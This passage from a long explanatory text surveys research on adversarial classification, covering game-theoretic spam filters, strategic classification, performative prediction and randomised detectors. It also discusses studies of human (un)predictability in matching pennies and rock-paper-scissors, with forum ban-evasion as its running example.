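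The defender could instead add a feature, with C back at its old cost of 3. Suppose the new feature is a strong clue that adds 2.0 to the score of this case but costs the evader only 0.5 to remove. The gap grows to 5.0, the lowest cost of evading detection is 5.5, and the evader still acts. Now suppose it is a weak clue that adds only 0.5 but costs 10 to change. The gap is then 3.5, changing B and C no longer closes it, and the lowest cost of evading detection is 6. Only the weak clue stops this evader, although the strong one would look better in any test on old data. Niverthi and colleagues reasoned similarly when they left usernames out of their classifier for Wikipedia.

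### Spam filters that expect camouflage

A defender who can predict how an evader will disguise a message can also work backwards from a disguised message to its possible originals. For each incoming message, the filter of Dalvi and colleagues finds the spam messages that would turn into it under their easiest camouflage, and adds up their probabilities to get the probability of seeing this message from a spammer. A message full of innocent words can then get a high score because a common kind of spam would look like that once camouflaged.

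This requires strong assumptions. Each player knows all of the other's costs and utilities, and the spammer also knows the fitted classifier. The spammer believes the filter is an ordinary one, while the defender believes the spammer plays optimally. Nobody has tampered with the training data. Changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly. Dalvi and colleagues concede that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think each side could usually make a rough guess.

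They tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer scored 20 for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word it added or replaced, except in one variant where it lost 0.1 for each character it added. The table gives the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

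| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adapted filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words at a fixed cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The spammer who could add words at a fixed cost got every message past the ordinary filter, and the adapted filter undid all of the damage. It also blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter. Because spam now seldom arrived unaltered, a legitimate message that resembled unaltered spam was less suspicious. These results show how much a defender can gain from knowing the spammer's budget and method exactly, but not how well the filter would do with a rough guess.

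Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. In each round the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the filter's latest verdicts and camouflaged messages against that model. When the spammer did this by adding words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. The added words became common in spam and stopped indicating legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. Once they were rare in spam, they indicated legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them. The adapted filter still did much better than the ordinary one in every round.

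An equilibrium exists in one special case, where each alteration of a case either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. Dalvi and colleagues left open whether one exists in general. Even if it does, finding it would usually be impractical, because the number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of features.

### An evader who has to learn the classifier

An outsider rarely knows a classifier's weights, so *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers an evader who learns by sending test cases and seeing which ones get through. The evader only needs to find a case that gets through and serves their purpose almost as well as the best one that would, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole classifier.

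They proved that this can be easy for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. If the features are continuous quantities, an evader can get as close as they like to the least burdensome change that avoids detection, and the number of queries grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. If the features are yes-or-no properties and every change is equally burdensome, the evader can always avoid detection with at most twice the minimum number of changes, even though finding out which features matter can be computationally hard.

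Lowd and Meek then trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked them in simulation. In more than half the successful runs, the disguised message needed at most 17 per cent more changes than the minimum, and it never needed more than 50 per cent extra. But the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the simulated spammer considered, and one run took nearly 6.5 million. In 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, the search failed at its first step.

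Lowd and Meek note that they designed the method to be easy to analyze, and that a spammer who knows the field could use far fewer queries. Even so, the number of queries needed is probably a bigger obstacle for ban evaders than for spammers. A spammer can send thousands of test messages to their own account, while a banned user testing a forum's classifier has to open accounts and risk losing them, and every test leaves a record. A forum can therefore make its classifier harder to learn by limiting how often one person can try. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what someone learns about a filter is still useful after the filter has been retrained.

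### Committing to a classifier that evaders will see

The adapted filter of Dalvi and colleagues is a best response to a spammer who is responding to the old filter. Once the new filter is in use, a spammer who notices will do something else. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer proposed a model without this weakness, the Stackelberg prediction game. In a Stackelberg game one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and responds. The defender therefore judges every possible classifier by how well it does after the evader has responded to that very classifier:

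total loss = loss on innocent cases + loss on malicious cases after their best response.

A classifier's loss against evaders who respond to it is hard to minimise, because each adjustment of the classifier changes the malicious cases. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, found an exact method for linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, but it could handle only dozens of features. Their approximate method handles thousands. It fits a classifier, simulates how each malicious training case would evade it, adds the altered cases to the training data with the label "malicious", and refits. It stops when the simulation produces no new cases, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. At that point, the classifier's loss against the simulated evader is no higher than its final training loss.

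The method resembles the update cycle of the previous section, but the new examples come from a simulation, so the defender doesn't have to wait for moderators to catch somebody. But the guarantee holds only if the simulation finds the evader's real best response. It doesn't cover an evader who finds an easier way to avoid detection than the simulation did.

In a Stackelberg game between a forum and its users, innocent users may also respond to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses school admissions as its example. The number of books in a household is correlated with a child's success at school, but if a school used it to select pupils, parents could fill their attics with unread books. In the formal game, Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may accept a penalty to change their features. Jury wants to classify people by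 their original features. Both players can benefit when a good student gets into a good school, so one player's gain isn't always the other's loss.

Jury's problem becomes manageable if the costs are separable, meaning that the cost of moving from features x to features y is c₂(y) − c₁(x), or zero if that is negative. The functions c₁ and c₂ can be anything. Suppose acceptance is worth 2, as in Hardt and colleagues' version. A person will move to an accepted y if c₂(y) − c₁(x) is less than 2. The only accepted y that matters is therefore the one with the lowest c₂, and everyone whose c₁(x) is high enough will reach it. Whatever classifier Jury publishes, the people who end up accepted are those above some cut-off on c₁. Jury needs only to find the best cut-off, which is far simpler than learning an arbitrary classifier.

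In the book example, the school can solve the problem by raising its threshold. Suppose it wants pupils from homes with more than 200 books, and a place is worth the price of 100 books to the parents. If the school asks for 300, a family with 150 won't buy the 150 it lacks, while a family with 250 will buy 50. The school accepts the right pupils, but some of the families it already wanted have to buy books. A forum that demands more evidence of good conduct from new accounts puts a similar burden on innocent newcomers.

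There is no such shortcut for general costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding a global optimum in strategic classification as computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues say that Brückner and Scheffer's game covers a particular kind of linear classifier, with squared distance as the cost of change. Squared distance isn't separable, so neither group's results include the other's.

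### How many mistakes a defender has to make

In online strategic classification, a forum publishes a classifier, a newcomer responds to it, and the forum learns whether its verdict was right before publishing the next classifier. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes, whatever order people arrive in.

Suppose there are N candidate classifiers and one of them is always right. If nobody responds to the classifier, the forum can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake by the forum eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, that is fewer than ten.

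Now suppose each newcomer can switch to any of k other profiles (combinations of features) if this gets them passed, and that one candidate classifier is right even after people have switched. Majority voting no longer works as well, but a more lenient rule does, in which the forum passes a profile if at least a fraction 1/(k + 2) of the remaining candidates would pass it.

If this rule passes an evader, all the candidates that pass the evader's final profile would have made the same mistake, and they make up at least 1/(k + 2) of the total. If the rule flags an innocent person, it also flags every profile that this person could have switched to. Each of these k + 1 profiles, including the person's own, has the support of fewer than 1/(k + 2) of the candidates. More than 1/(k + 2) of them therefore pass none of the profiles, and these candidates are wrong too. Every mistake thus eliminates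 at least a fraction 1/(k + 2) of the candidates, which gives

number of mistakes ≤ (k + 2) ln N.

For 1,000 candidates and 20 alternative profiles, the limit is about 152 mistakes, compared with fewer than ten when nobody responds.

The dependence on k is unavoidable if the forum uses a fixed rule that newcomers can see. Suppose people can switch from a central profile to any of k outer ones, but from an outer profile only to the centre. Each of k candidate rules passes just one outer profile, a different one for each rule. If the forum flags everything, it can wrongly flag an innocent person at the centre and learn nothing about which candidate is right. If it passes the centre, an evader can get through by switching there from an outer profile. If it passes an outer profile, an evader who starts there can get through. Each mistake rules out at most one candidate, so the forum can make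 k − 1 mistakes before only one candidate is left. With k = 20 that is 19 mistakes, while majority voting among the 20 candidates would make at most four if nobody could switch.

These bounds support the lesson about features that are hard to change. Such features leave fewer profiles within an evader's reach, and the number of mistakes depends on how many there are. But the bounds assume that the forum learns the truth about every newcomer, which it won't if a successful evader stays undiscovered.

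### Classifiers that vary at random

A defender who commits to a fixed rule shows evaders exactly how much they have to change to pass. In the worked example, the evader gave up 5 to gain 6. Suppose the defender also checks one in five altered cases at random, and the check always exposes them. The expected gain falls to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 given up. Evasion is then no longer worthwhile, even though four in five altered cases still get through.

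In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio work out how a defender should randomise. Both players choose at the same time. An attacker is present with probability p and picks an attack, which brings a reward even if the defender detects it. If the defender does detect it, the attacker loses a fixed amount and the defender gains the same amount. Innocent behaviour varies at random, and each false alarm reduces the defender's payoff.

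Most versions of this game have no equilibrium without randomness, because the attacker would respond to a fixed classifier with the best attack that escapes it, and the defender would respond to a fixed attack by flagging exactly that attack. At equilibrium, the defender can do as well as possible by choosing at random among simple rules, each of which flags anything whose reward to an attacker is above some level.

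The attacker's incentives determine the probabilities. To keep the attacker from favouring one attack over another, the extra risk of a more rewarding attack has to cancel out the extra reward. Each step up in reward must therefore raise the probability of detection by

(increase in reward) ÷ (cost of detection).

In one of their numerical examples, each additional attack on a target brings a reward of 1, and detection carries a penalty of 120. Over the range in which both players randomise, each additional attack raises the probability of detection by 1/120, or about 0.8 percentage points.

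In the interior of that range, the attacker copies innocent people, choosing each level of activity in proportion to how often innocent people show it. The odds that someone showing a given behaviour is an attacker then equal the loss from a false alarm divided by the gain from a detection. At those odds, the recorded features give the defender no reason to prefer flagging the case or letting it pass. The detector is still useful because it has already pushed the attacker into behaving like an innocent person, and the most rewarding attacks carry the highest risk.

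Dritsoula and colleagues say the model doesn't apply to spammers, because it assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, and a spammer gets nothing from a message that the filter blocks. The model fits someone who spreads false news or a malicious app, since the damage is done before anyone removes it. It also fits a banned user whose abuse people read before a moderator deletes it, provided that the penalty for losing an account is about the same whatever the user did with it. The model includes one kind of attacker and a single encounter, and it assumes that both players know all the costs.

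### When retraining settles down

Most defenders simply retrain, with no guarantee that this will work, rather than solving a game or randomising. Perdomo and colleagues studied when repeated retraining converges. In their notation, D(θ) is the data that arise under the current model θ. Retraining means fitting the best model to D(θ), deploying it, collecting new data and fitting again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that arise when it is deployed, because retraining would then return the same model.

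Three quantities determine whether retraining reaches such a point. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the model does:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The loss, which measures how badly a model fits a case, supplies the other two quantities. It must curve upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ, so that there is one clearly best model. The slope of the loss must also change smoothly, by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in the parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* states the result: if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1:

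‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

θ₀ is the first model, θₜ is the model after t rounds, and θ_PS is the stable one.

Suppose a forum estimates how many harmless posts returned users make, on average, before they resume an old quarrel. If the estimate is θ, the users respond by making 1 + εθ harmless posts on average. The forum minimizes half the squared error, so each new estimate is the latest average, and γ and β are both 1. Starting from zero, with ε = 0.5, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1 they are 1, 2, 3 and keep growing. With ε = 1.5 they are 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and grow by more each time. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses an example of the same form to show that gradual updates also diverge once ε exceeds γ/β, whatever the step size.

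Retraining can also cycle. If returned users make 1 − θ harmless posts instead, the estimates alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Sensitivity does not depend on the direction of the response, so it is still 1, and the condition ε < γ/β fails again. The spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues alternated similarly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in some problems no stable model exists.

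A single evader with fixed costs can violate the condition. In the worked example, B and C are just enough to close a gap of 3.0. If the defender changes the weights so that the gap is 3.01, the evader gives up and returns to the original behaviour. This tiny change in the classifier causes a large change in the data, so no finite ε satisfies the condition. With many evaders whose costs and gains differ, only a few are close to giving up at any given time, and the data as a whole may change smoothly.

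The condition is easier to meet if only part of the data reacts to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* shows that if the reacting share never exceeds 1 − α, retraining settles as long as ε < γ/((1 − α)β). When returned users make up 1 per cent of newcomers and nobody else reacts, the forum can tolerate a hundred times more sensitivity than if everyone reacted. But the classifier settles because the evaders are too few to change it much, and it may still miss all of them. Outside changes, such as new slang, also keep moving the stable point.

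A stable model isn't necessarily a good one either. In the example with ε = 0.5, the forum ends up with a correct estimate, but returned users now make twice as many harmless posts before they give themselves away. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest loss on the data that the model brings about. They show that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is well behaved and the data are not too sensitive. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where, for ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, to a stable model with the highest loss of all. A defender therefore can't conclude that a classifier works well just because retraining no longer changes it.

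### Unknown costs, careless evaders and new methods

Defenders seldom know how hard a change is for an evader, but researchers usually argue that a rough estimate is enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only approximately right and with more or less gaming than the theory predicted. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming. Li and Vorobeychik also found that their retraining method remained effective when the evader behaved differently from the simulated one.

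A rough estimate of the costs helps on average, but mistakes near the break-even point can do serious harm. If the defender in the worked example believes that C costs 5 when it costs 3, they will wrongly calculate that evasion is unprofitable, and the evader will get through. It is safer to leave a margin, so that evasion would still be unprofitable if some changes cost less than they seem to.

Another objection is that real evaders don't calculate. Dalvi and colleagues themselves call the assumption of optimal play highly unrealistic. Some departures from it are only differences in how hard evasion is or how much the evader gains. A troll who enjoys outwitting moderators gains more from evasion, for example, and the defender can account for that by entering a higher gain in the model. That adjustment doesn't account for an evader who simply plays badly. How far people fall short of optimal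 play is covered in a later section.

An attacker's mistakes don't always help the defender. The adapted filter of Dalvi and colleagues checks whether a message could be spam disguised with the least possible effort. If a spammer changes more than necessary, the message may not fit that pattern, and the filter then judges it just as the ordinary filter would. Randomised classifiers are safer in this respect. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the attacker does. This guarantee depends on having the right payoffs and the right picture of innocent behaviour.

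The hardest assumption to justify is that the defender can list every possible change. Li and Vorobeychik's earlier paper, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, shows what happens when evaders can replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, such as a synonym. Models before it added a cost for each difference from the original message, so they overestimated the cost of evasion. In the worked example, raising the cost of C to 5 doesn't help if a substitute with a cost of 1 has the same effect for the evader.

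Li and Vorobeychik also found that discarding all but the most informative features makes this worse. Engineers often do this to keep a classifier from learning accidents of the training data. Against simulated evaders, the best number of features was usually higher than in ordinary tests, because evaders can use discarded features as substitutes and the classifier won't detect them. The lesson about features that are hard to change is therefore not a reason to measure only a few features.

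One remedy is to treat all the substitutes as a single feature, so that swapping one for another changes nothing. This simple method often did better than two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's game on a collection of Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on the linguistics mailing list. A full Stackelberg model that included substitution did better than the alternatives on all three data sets in the study.

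Both remedies still need someone to list which features can replace each other, and an evader may think of a replacement that isn't on the list. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that such classifiers will always need regular human intervention because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. They suggested letting people add new features in each round of the game.

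## Predicting people who try to be unpredictable

Game models of evasion usually assume that evaders find their best response to a classifier. The best response to a program that predicts people's choices can be to choose at random. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, where a player gains by predicting the opponent and loses by being predictable.

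### Why random play is safe

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then show their choices. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If a person chooses by tossing a fair coin every round, a computer program trying to match those choices will win half the rounds on average, regardless of its data or algorithm, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one.

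In a penny-matching game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, as if by flipping a coin. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that the game ends level on average as long as either player does this. Flipping a coin therefore protects a person from losing on average, but it also keeps them from winning on average, even against a program with obvious habits.

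Now suppose the person has habits and the program predicts correctly with probability p. It gains a point with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain per round is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If the program predicts each choice correctly with probability p = 0.55, its expected lead grows by 0.1 per round and reaches 30 after 300 rounds. The standard deviation of the lead is then √(300 × 0.99), or about 17, so the program would still be level or behind about one time in twenty. Against a coin, it would lead by 30 or more about as often by luck. After 30 rounds, the expected lead is 3, with a standard deviation of 5.4. Even a person with real habits can therefore look unpredictable for a long time.

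### Shannon's mind-reading machine

In the early 1950s two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, each built a machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. Shannon, the founder of information theory, described his in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". In it he mentions both the game theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern and Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", in which a character wins by working out what his opponents will do. Shannon writes that his machine is "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's" (quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*).

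*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how the machine worked. The machine kept track of whether the person won the round before last, whether they then repeated their choice or switched, and whether they won the last round. For each of the eight possible combinations, it stored whether the person repeated or switched the last two times that combination came up. If they did the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it played at random. For example, suppose a person wins with heads, repeats heads and loses. If they switched the last two times they won, repeated their choice and lost, the machine predicts tails.

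Hagelbarger's machine, SEER (Sequence Extrapolating Robot), used the same kind of situations but kept a running count for each. The count couldn't go above 3 or below −3, so old habits soon stopped affecting it. According to Tian and colleagues, SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 per cent. That is about 6.5 standard deviations above an even score, so its opponents clearly had habits. But the advantage was small, with an expected lead of only 20 wins over 300 rounds.

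The two engineers also connected their machines to each other, and Shannon's simpler one won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got almost the same result in ten simulated matches, with SEER ahead in three after 50 rounds but behind in all ten after 200. They also wrote a program that looked for longer repeated patterns, and it beat both machines. An opponent can thus exploit a predictor's own habits, and playing at random when it has little evidence gives the predictor some protection.

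Tian and colleagues based a newer program on the idea that people think only a few steps ahead. At the lowest level, a person expects the program to repeat its last choice. At the next level, they assume the program expects them to repeat their own last choice, so they switch. The program estimates a person's level and how it tends to change after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

### Several predictors in one program

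Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, so there are more possible habits. The safe strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time. If a person does this, the opponent's lead after 300 rounds averages zero with a standard deviation of about 14.

Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation uses each move equally often but is completely predictable. MIT Technology Review's *How to win at rock paper scissors* (2014) describes an experiment in which Zhijian Wang and colleagues had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six. The students' choices looked random on average, but the order of their moves contained patterns that an opponent could exploit.

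In *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play* (Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez, 2021), 90 people played 100 rounds in pairs. As a group they used the three moves about equally often, but for 36 of them the next move depended on whether they had just won, drawn or lost. The researchers had also changed the payoffs, so the proportions that no opponent could exploit were one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Players had to discover this during the game, and they didn't adjust. Equal proportions are safe only when the payoffs are symmetrical. In this game, an opponent who always played rock against someone using equal proportions would have averaged 2.33 points a round to the other player's 1.67.

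In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a program from several Markov models, each of which predicts a person's next move from a fixed number of previous ones. If the person has just played paper and then scissors, a model with a memory of two bases its prediction on what they played after earlier occurrences of that pair. A model with a longer memory can pick up more complicated habits but needs more data. There are nine possible pairs of moves but 243 possible sequences of five, so each sequence of five comes up only about once on average in 300 rounds.

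The main version of the program had five models, with memories of one to five moves. Each model made a prediction every round, and the program used the one with the best score over recent rounds. Wang and colleagues call the number of rounds counted the focus length and set it to five. In one of their examples, the model with a memory of one was ahead by 2 points overall but had scored 0 over the last five rounds. The model with a memory of four had scored 3 over those rounds, so the program used it next. Choosing the focus length involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a training window.

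The researchers recruited 52 students, told them they were playing against an AI and paid them according to their results. Forty-one played the five-model version, and 11 played a version with ten models and a focus length of ten. Each match lasted 300 rounds. The program beat more than 95 per cent of the students. One student finished 4 points ahead, which is well within the range of chance. In the most one-sided match, the program won 198 rounds and lost 47.

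The five-model version led by about 37 points on average, and the other by about 36. Most of this came from the order of the students' moves, and little from their favouring one move. They played rock 107 times on average, paper 96 and scissors 97, so an opponent who always played paper would have gained only about 10 points.

Counting only who won exaggerates how predictable some of the students were. Three of the 11 who faced the ten-model version lost by 10 points or fewer, which could easily happen to someone playing at random. The value of switching between models is also uncertain. The full program beat those 11 students by an average of 36 points, while the model with a memory of four, used alone on the same moves, would have beaten all of them, by an average of 48. But the students were reacting to the full program and might have played differently against that one model. Also, nobody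 could have known in advance which model would do best.

### Habits that people can and can't change

In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) tested which habits people can change when an opponent exploits them. They assigned each of 194 undergraduates to play 300 rounds against one of eight bots, without telling the students how their opponent worked. They excluded one student because of a technical error and another who was clearly not trying.

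Each bot tracked one kind of habit, predicted the student's most likely move and played the move that beats it. The simplest bots kept three counts. One of these bots counted how often the student switched to the move that beats their last one (such as paper after rock), switched to the move that loses to it, or repeated it. More complex bots kept separate counts depending on, for example, the student's previous move or the result of the last round. The most complex bots kept 27 counts. One of these bots tracked what the student played after each possible pair of their own previous two moves.

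| Counts kept by the bot | Number of bots | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | Students beat both |
| 9 | 3 | Students beat one, and the other two matches were about even |
| 27 | 3 | All three bots beat the students |

Against the two simplest bots, 17 of 21 and 22 of 26 students won more rounds than they lost. Against the two strongest, only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 avoided a net loss. The bots' average results ranged from about 50 more losses than wins to about 50 more wins than losses.

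Random play would only have held the simple bots to a draw, so the students must have found a way to exploit them. Suppose a bot has counted 12 moves up, 9 repeats and 9 moves down. After the student plays rock, the bot predicts paper and plays scissors. The student can win by repeating rock, and can do this three times before repeats become as common as moves up. Shannon's machine would have been harder to exploit like this because it played at random when a habit was inconsistent, whereas Brockbank and Vul's bots chose at random only to break ties.

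The bots most successfully exploited the habits that had been strongest in an earlier experiment in which people played each other. The correlation between habit strength and the bots' success was 0.96 across the eight bots. The students were better at changing habits that depended on the opponent's moves than habits that depended only on their own moves.

Brockbank and Vul conclude that people essentially cannot break out of their more complex patterns. Loss of motivation probably doesn't explain the result, since students gave similar answers to questions about effort whichever bot they had played. Complex habits may have been hard to change because the students couldn't remember enough or had trouble using what they remembered. Brockbank and Vul suggest repeating the experiment with the bot's strategy visible throughout. This would also show how much an evader gains from knowing how a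 classifier works.

A follow-up article, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), also studied the opposite task, in which people try to exploit patterns in a bot's moves. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for 218 people. The bots followed a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time. People won 58 to 67 per cent of rounds against the four simplest bots and about 40 per cent against two that responded to the last result. Against the most complex bot they won 34 per cent, no better than chance. An evader may therefore be unable to exploit a complicated detector, even a consistent one.

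Cross and colleagues then gave the same task to an agent built on GPT-4o, a large language model. The agent proposed explanations of the bot's behaviour and kept those that predicted its moves well. It mostly did well and badly against the same bots as people did, but it lost to a bot that copied the player's last move, which people exploited easily. When the researchers described each bot's strategy to the agent, it won over 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven, so its main difficulty was thinking of the right explanation. People may have the same difficulty, but similar scores are weak evidence for that, especially because the main comparison used only three runs of the agent for each bot.

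Some people are better at this than others, and it is hard to tell in advance who they are. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) compared people's results in rock-paper-scissors with their scores on tests of empathy, spatial reasoning and understanding what others think. Of the individual tests, only one predicted success, and only moderately. It measured recursive thinking, such as following what one person believes about another's beliefs.

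### Learning to be random

People asked to imitate a series of coin tosses usually switch between heads and tails too often and produce too few long runs. Feedback can at least partly correct this. In a 1986 experiment by Allen Neuringer, described by Brockbank and Vul, people tried to produce random binary sequences and repeatedly received feedback on several statistical measures of them. Eventually their sequences were indistinguishable from computer-generated ones on those measures.

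The result applies only to the measures that people had seen. Someone can learn to switch exactly half the time and still have a habit that depends on the last four choices. Neuringer's finding is still a problem for a detector that reveals its scores, because people can use the scores to practise. It also suggests that the students failed against the 27-count bots partly because of poor feedback, since they could see that they were losing but not which habit was responsible.

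Competition also helps people act randomly. Brockbank and Vul cite experiments by Rapoport and Budescu in which people chose more randomly when playing matching pennies than when asked to produce a random sequence. They also cite studies of tennis serves and football penalties in which professionals, who have years of practice and a strong incentive to be unpredictable, came close to random play. But a small habit would be hard to find in a short record. If someone could predict a player's choice between left and right 55 per cent of the time, then over 50 penalties they would expect 5 more correct predictions than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 7.

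Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, suggest how competition might have this effect. If one player favours rock, an alert opponent plays more paper, and the first player then has a reason to stop favouring rock. In 108 matches of 300 rounds each, when a player responded more strongly to an opponent's most common recent move, the opponent tended to play a more even mix of moves afterwards. The researchers also used repeated patterns to measure each sequence's complexity, and a few sequences from matches between people were more complex than any that people had produced against a computer playing at random.

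However, only nine people took part, and each played all the others three times, so the 216 sequences are far from independent. The researchers didn't control how players responded to each other, and they say an experiment would have to do so to establish the cause. A few unusually complex sequences also don't show that people usually become unpredictable under pressure.

Much more data come from the BIG Bell Test, in which physicists used human choices to set their instruments in 13 tests of local realism, the view that physical properties exist independently of observation and that no influence travels faster than light. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 100,000 people made 97,347,490 choices between 0 and 1 in an online game. A program based on a Markov model predicted each choice, and players scored better when the prediction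 was wrong. This gave them a reason to be unpredictable and feedback on how well they were doing.

Even so, 52.4 per cent of the choices were 0, and players switched from one digit to the other 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for a fair coin. An opponent who always predicted 0 would gain about 14 points in 300 rounds. One who always predicted a switch would gain about 84, with a standard deviation of 17. But the game also rewarded speed, and people with more time to think might be less predictable. The figures are also averages, so some players may not have had these habits. The physicists could still use the choices despite these patterns, because they mainly needed the choices to be independent of the particles.

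A person can avoid all these mistakes by using a coin or dice. Kim and colleagues note that people have long done this in games, gambling and divination, perhaps because they recognised that they were bad at being random. If students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had rolled a die for each move, neither version of the program could have beaten them except by luck. The predictors' success therefore shows how people behave when they rely on their own judgement, and a careful evader could do better.

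Outside such games, random choices are less useful. In matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good as long as the opponent can't predict the choice. But a banned user who returns to continue a particular quarrel can't choose topics at random without giving up the purpose of returning. They could randomise when they post, but that would leave their writing style and the pages they visit unchanged. How often they can safely make each choice also depends on how innocent members behave, and the safe frequencies are unlikely to be equal.

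### What the games leave out

A program that plays rock-paper-scissors records every move, can check its prediction after each round, and gets all 300 moves from one person, whereas a user who returns to a forum starts a new record with each account. A typical future evader on Wikipedia made 15 edits before the ban. If each edit gave a predictor the same advantage as a round at p = 0.55, the expected lead would be 1.5, with a standard deviation of 3.9. An edit contains much more information than a choice between heads and tails, but the forum has to connect the new account to the old one before it can use the old record.

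The forum's task also differs from the one in these experiments, where programs predict what a known opponent will do next. The task on the forum is to identify which member is the banned user. A habit that most people share, such as switching too often, helps with prediction but can't distinguish one person from another, so individual habits are more useful for identification. Wang and colleagues found that the best model varied greatly from one student to the next, which suggests that people are predictable in different ways. The study didn't test whether those differences could identify anyone.

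Protecting wildlife from poachers is a similar guessing game, but with much poorer data. Suppose rangers use a classifier to predict where poachers will set snares. As on the forum, undiscovered cases count as innocent, so an area with no recorded snares may just be one that rangers seldom searched. If patrols always go where the predicted risk is highest, they will keep finding most of their snares there, even if poachers are just as active elsewhere.

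To test such a classifier, rangers would need to patrol areas of high and low predicted risk with equal effort, without knowing which were which. If they found more snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas, that would show the predictions were useful at that time. To find out whether poachers adapt, rangers would need to repeat the patrols over a longer period. If they then found fewer snares in the high-risk areas, the poachers might have given up or moved, and only continued patrols in the low-risk areas could show which.

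## Whether hiding leaves a trace of its own

People who try to hide might share habits even if they hide in different ways, just as people who try to be random tend to switch too often. If so, a detector could look for signs of hiding without knowing who the evader is or what tactic they use.

### One trace or many

The trace-of-concealment hypothesis holds that people who are hiding something differ measurably from people who aren't, and that part of this difference is the same for every tactic. It is easy to confuse with a weaker claim, that each tactic leaves some trace of its own:

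weaker claim: for every tactic, some classifier detects it

hypothesis: some classifier detects every tactic.

Suppose three banned users return to the forum. One writes in short, plain sentences, one copies a newspaper columnist, and one puts every post through a translation program. If moderators catch enough people using each tactic, engineers can train a separate classifier for each. All three classifiers may work but might still be useless against a fourth tactic. To catch people using a new tactic, the forum needs to detect something that all hiders have in common, such as the effort of hiding.

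To test whether hiding leaves a trace of its own, researchers have to leave a tactic out of the training data and then measure how many people using it the classifier catches at a low false positive rate. An experiment that trains and tests on the same tactics supports only the weaker claim that the classifier can detect tactics it was trained on.

### Sixty-eight people disguise their writing

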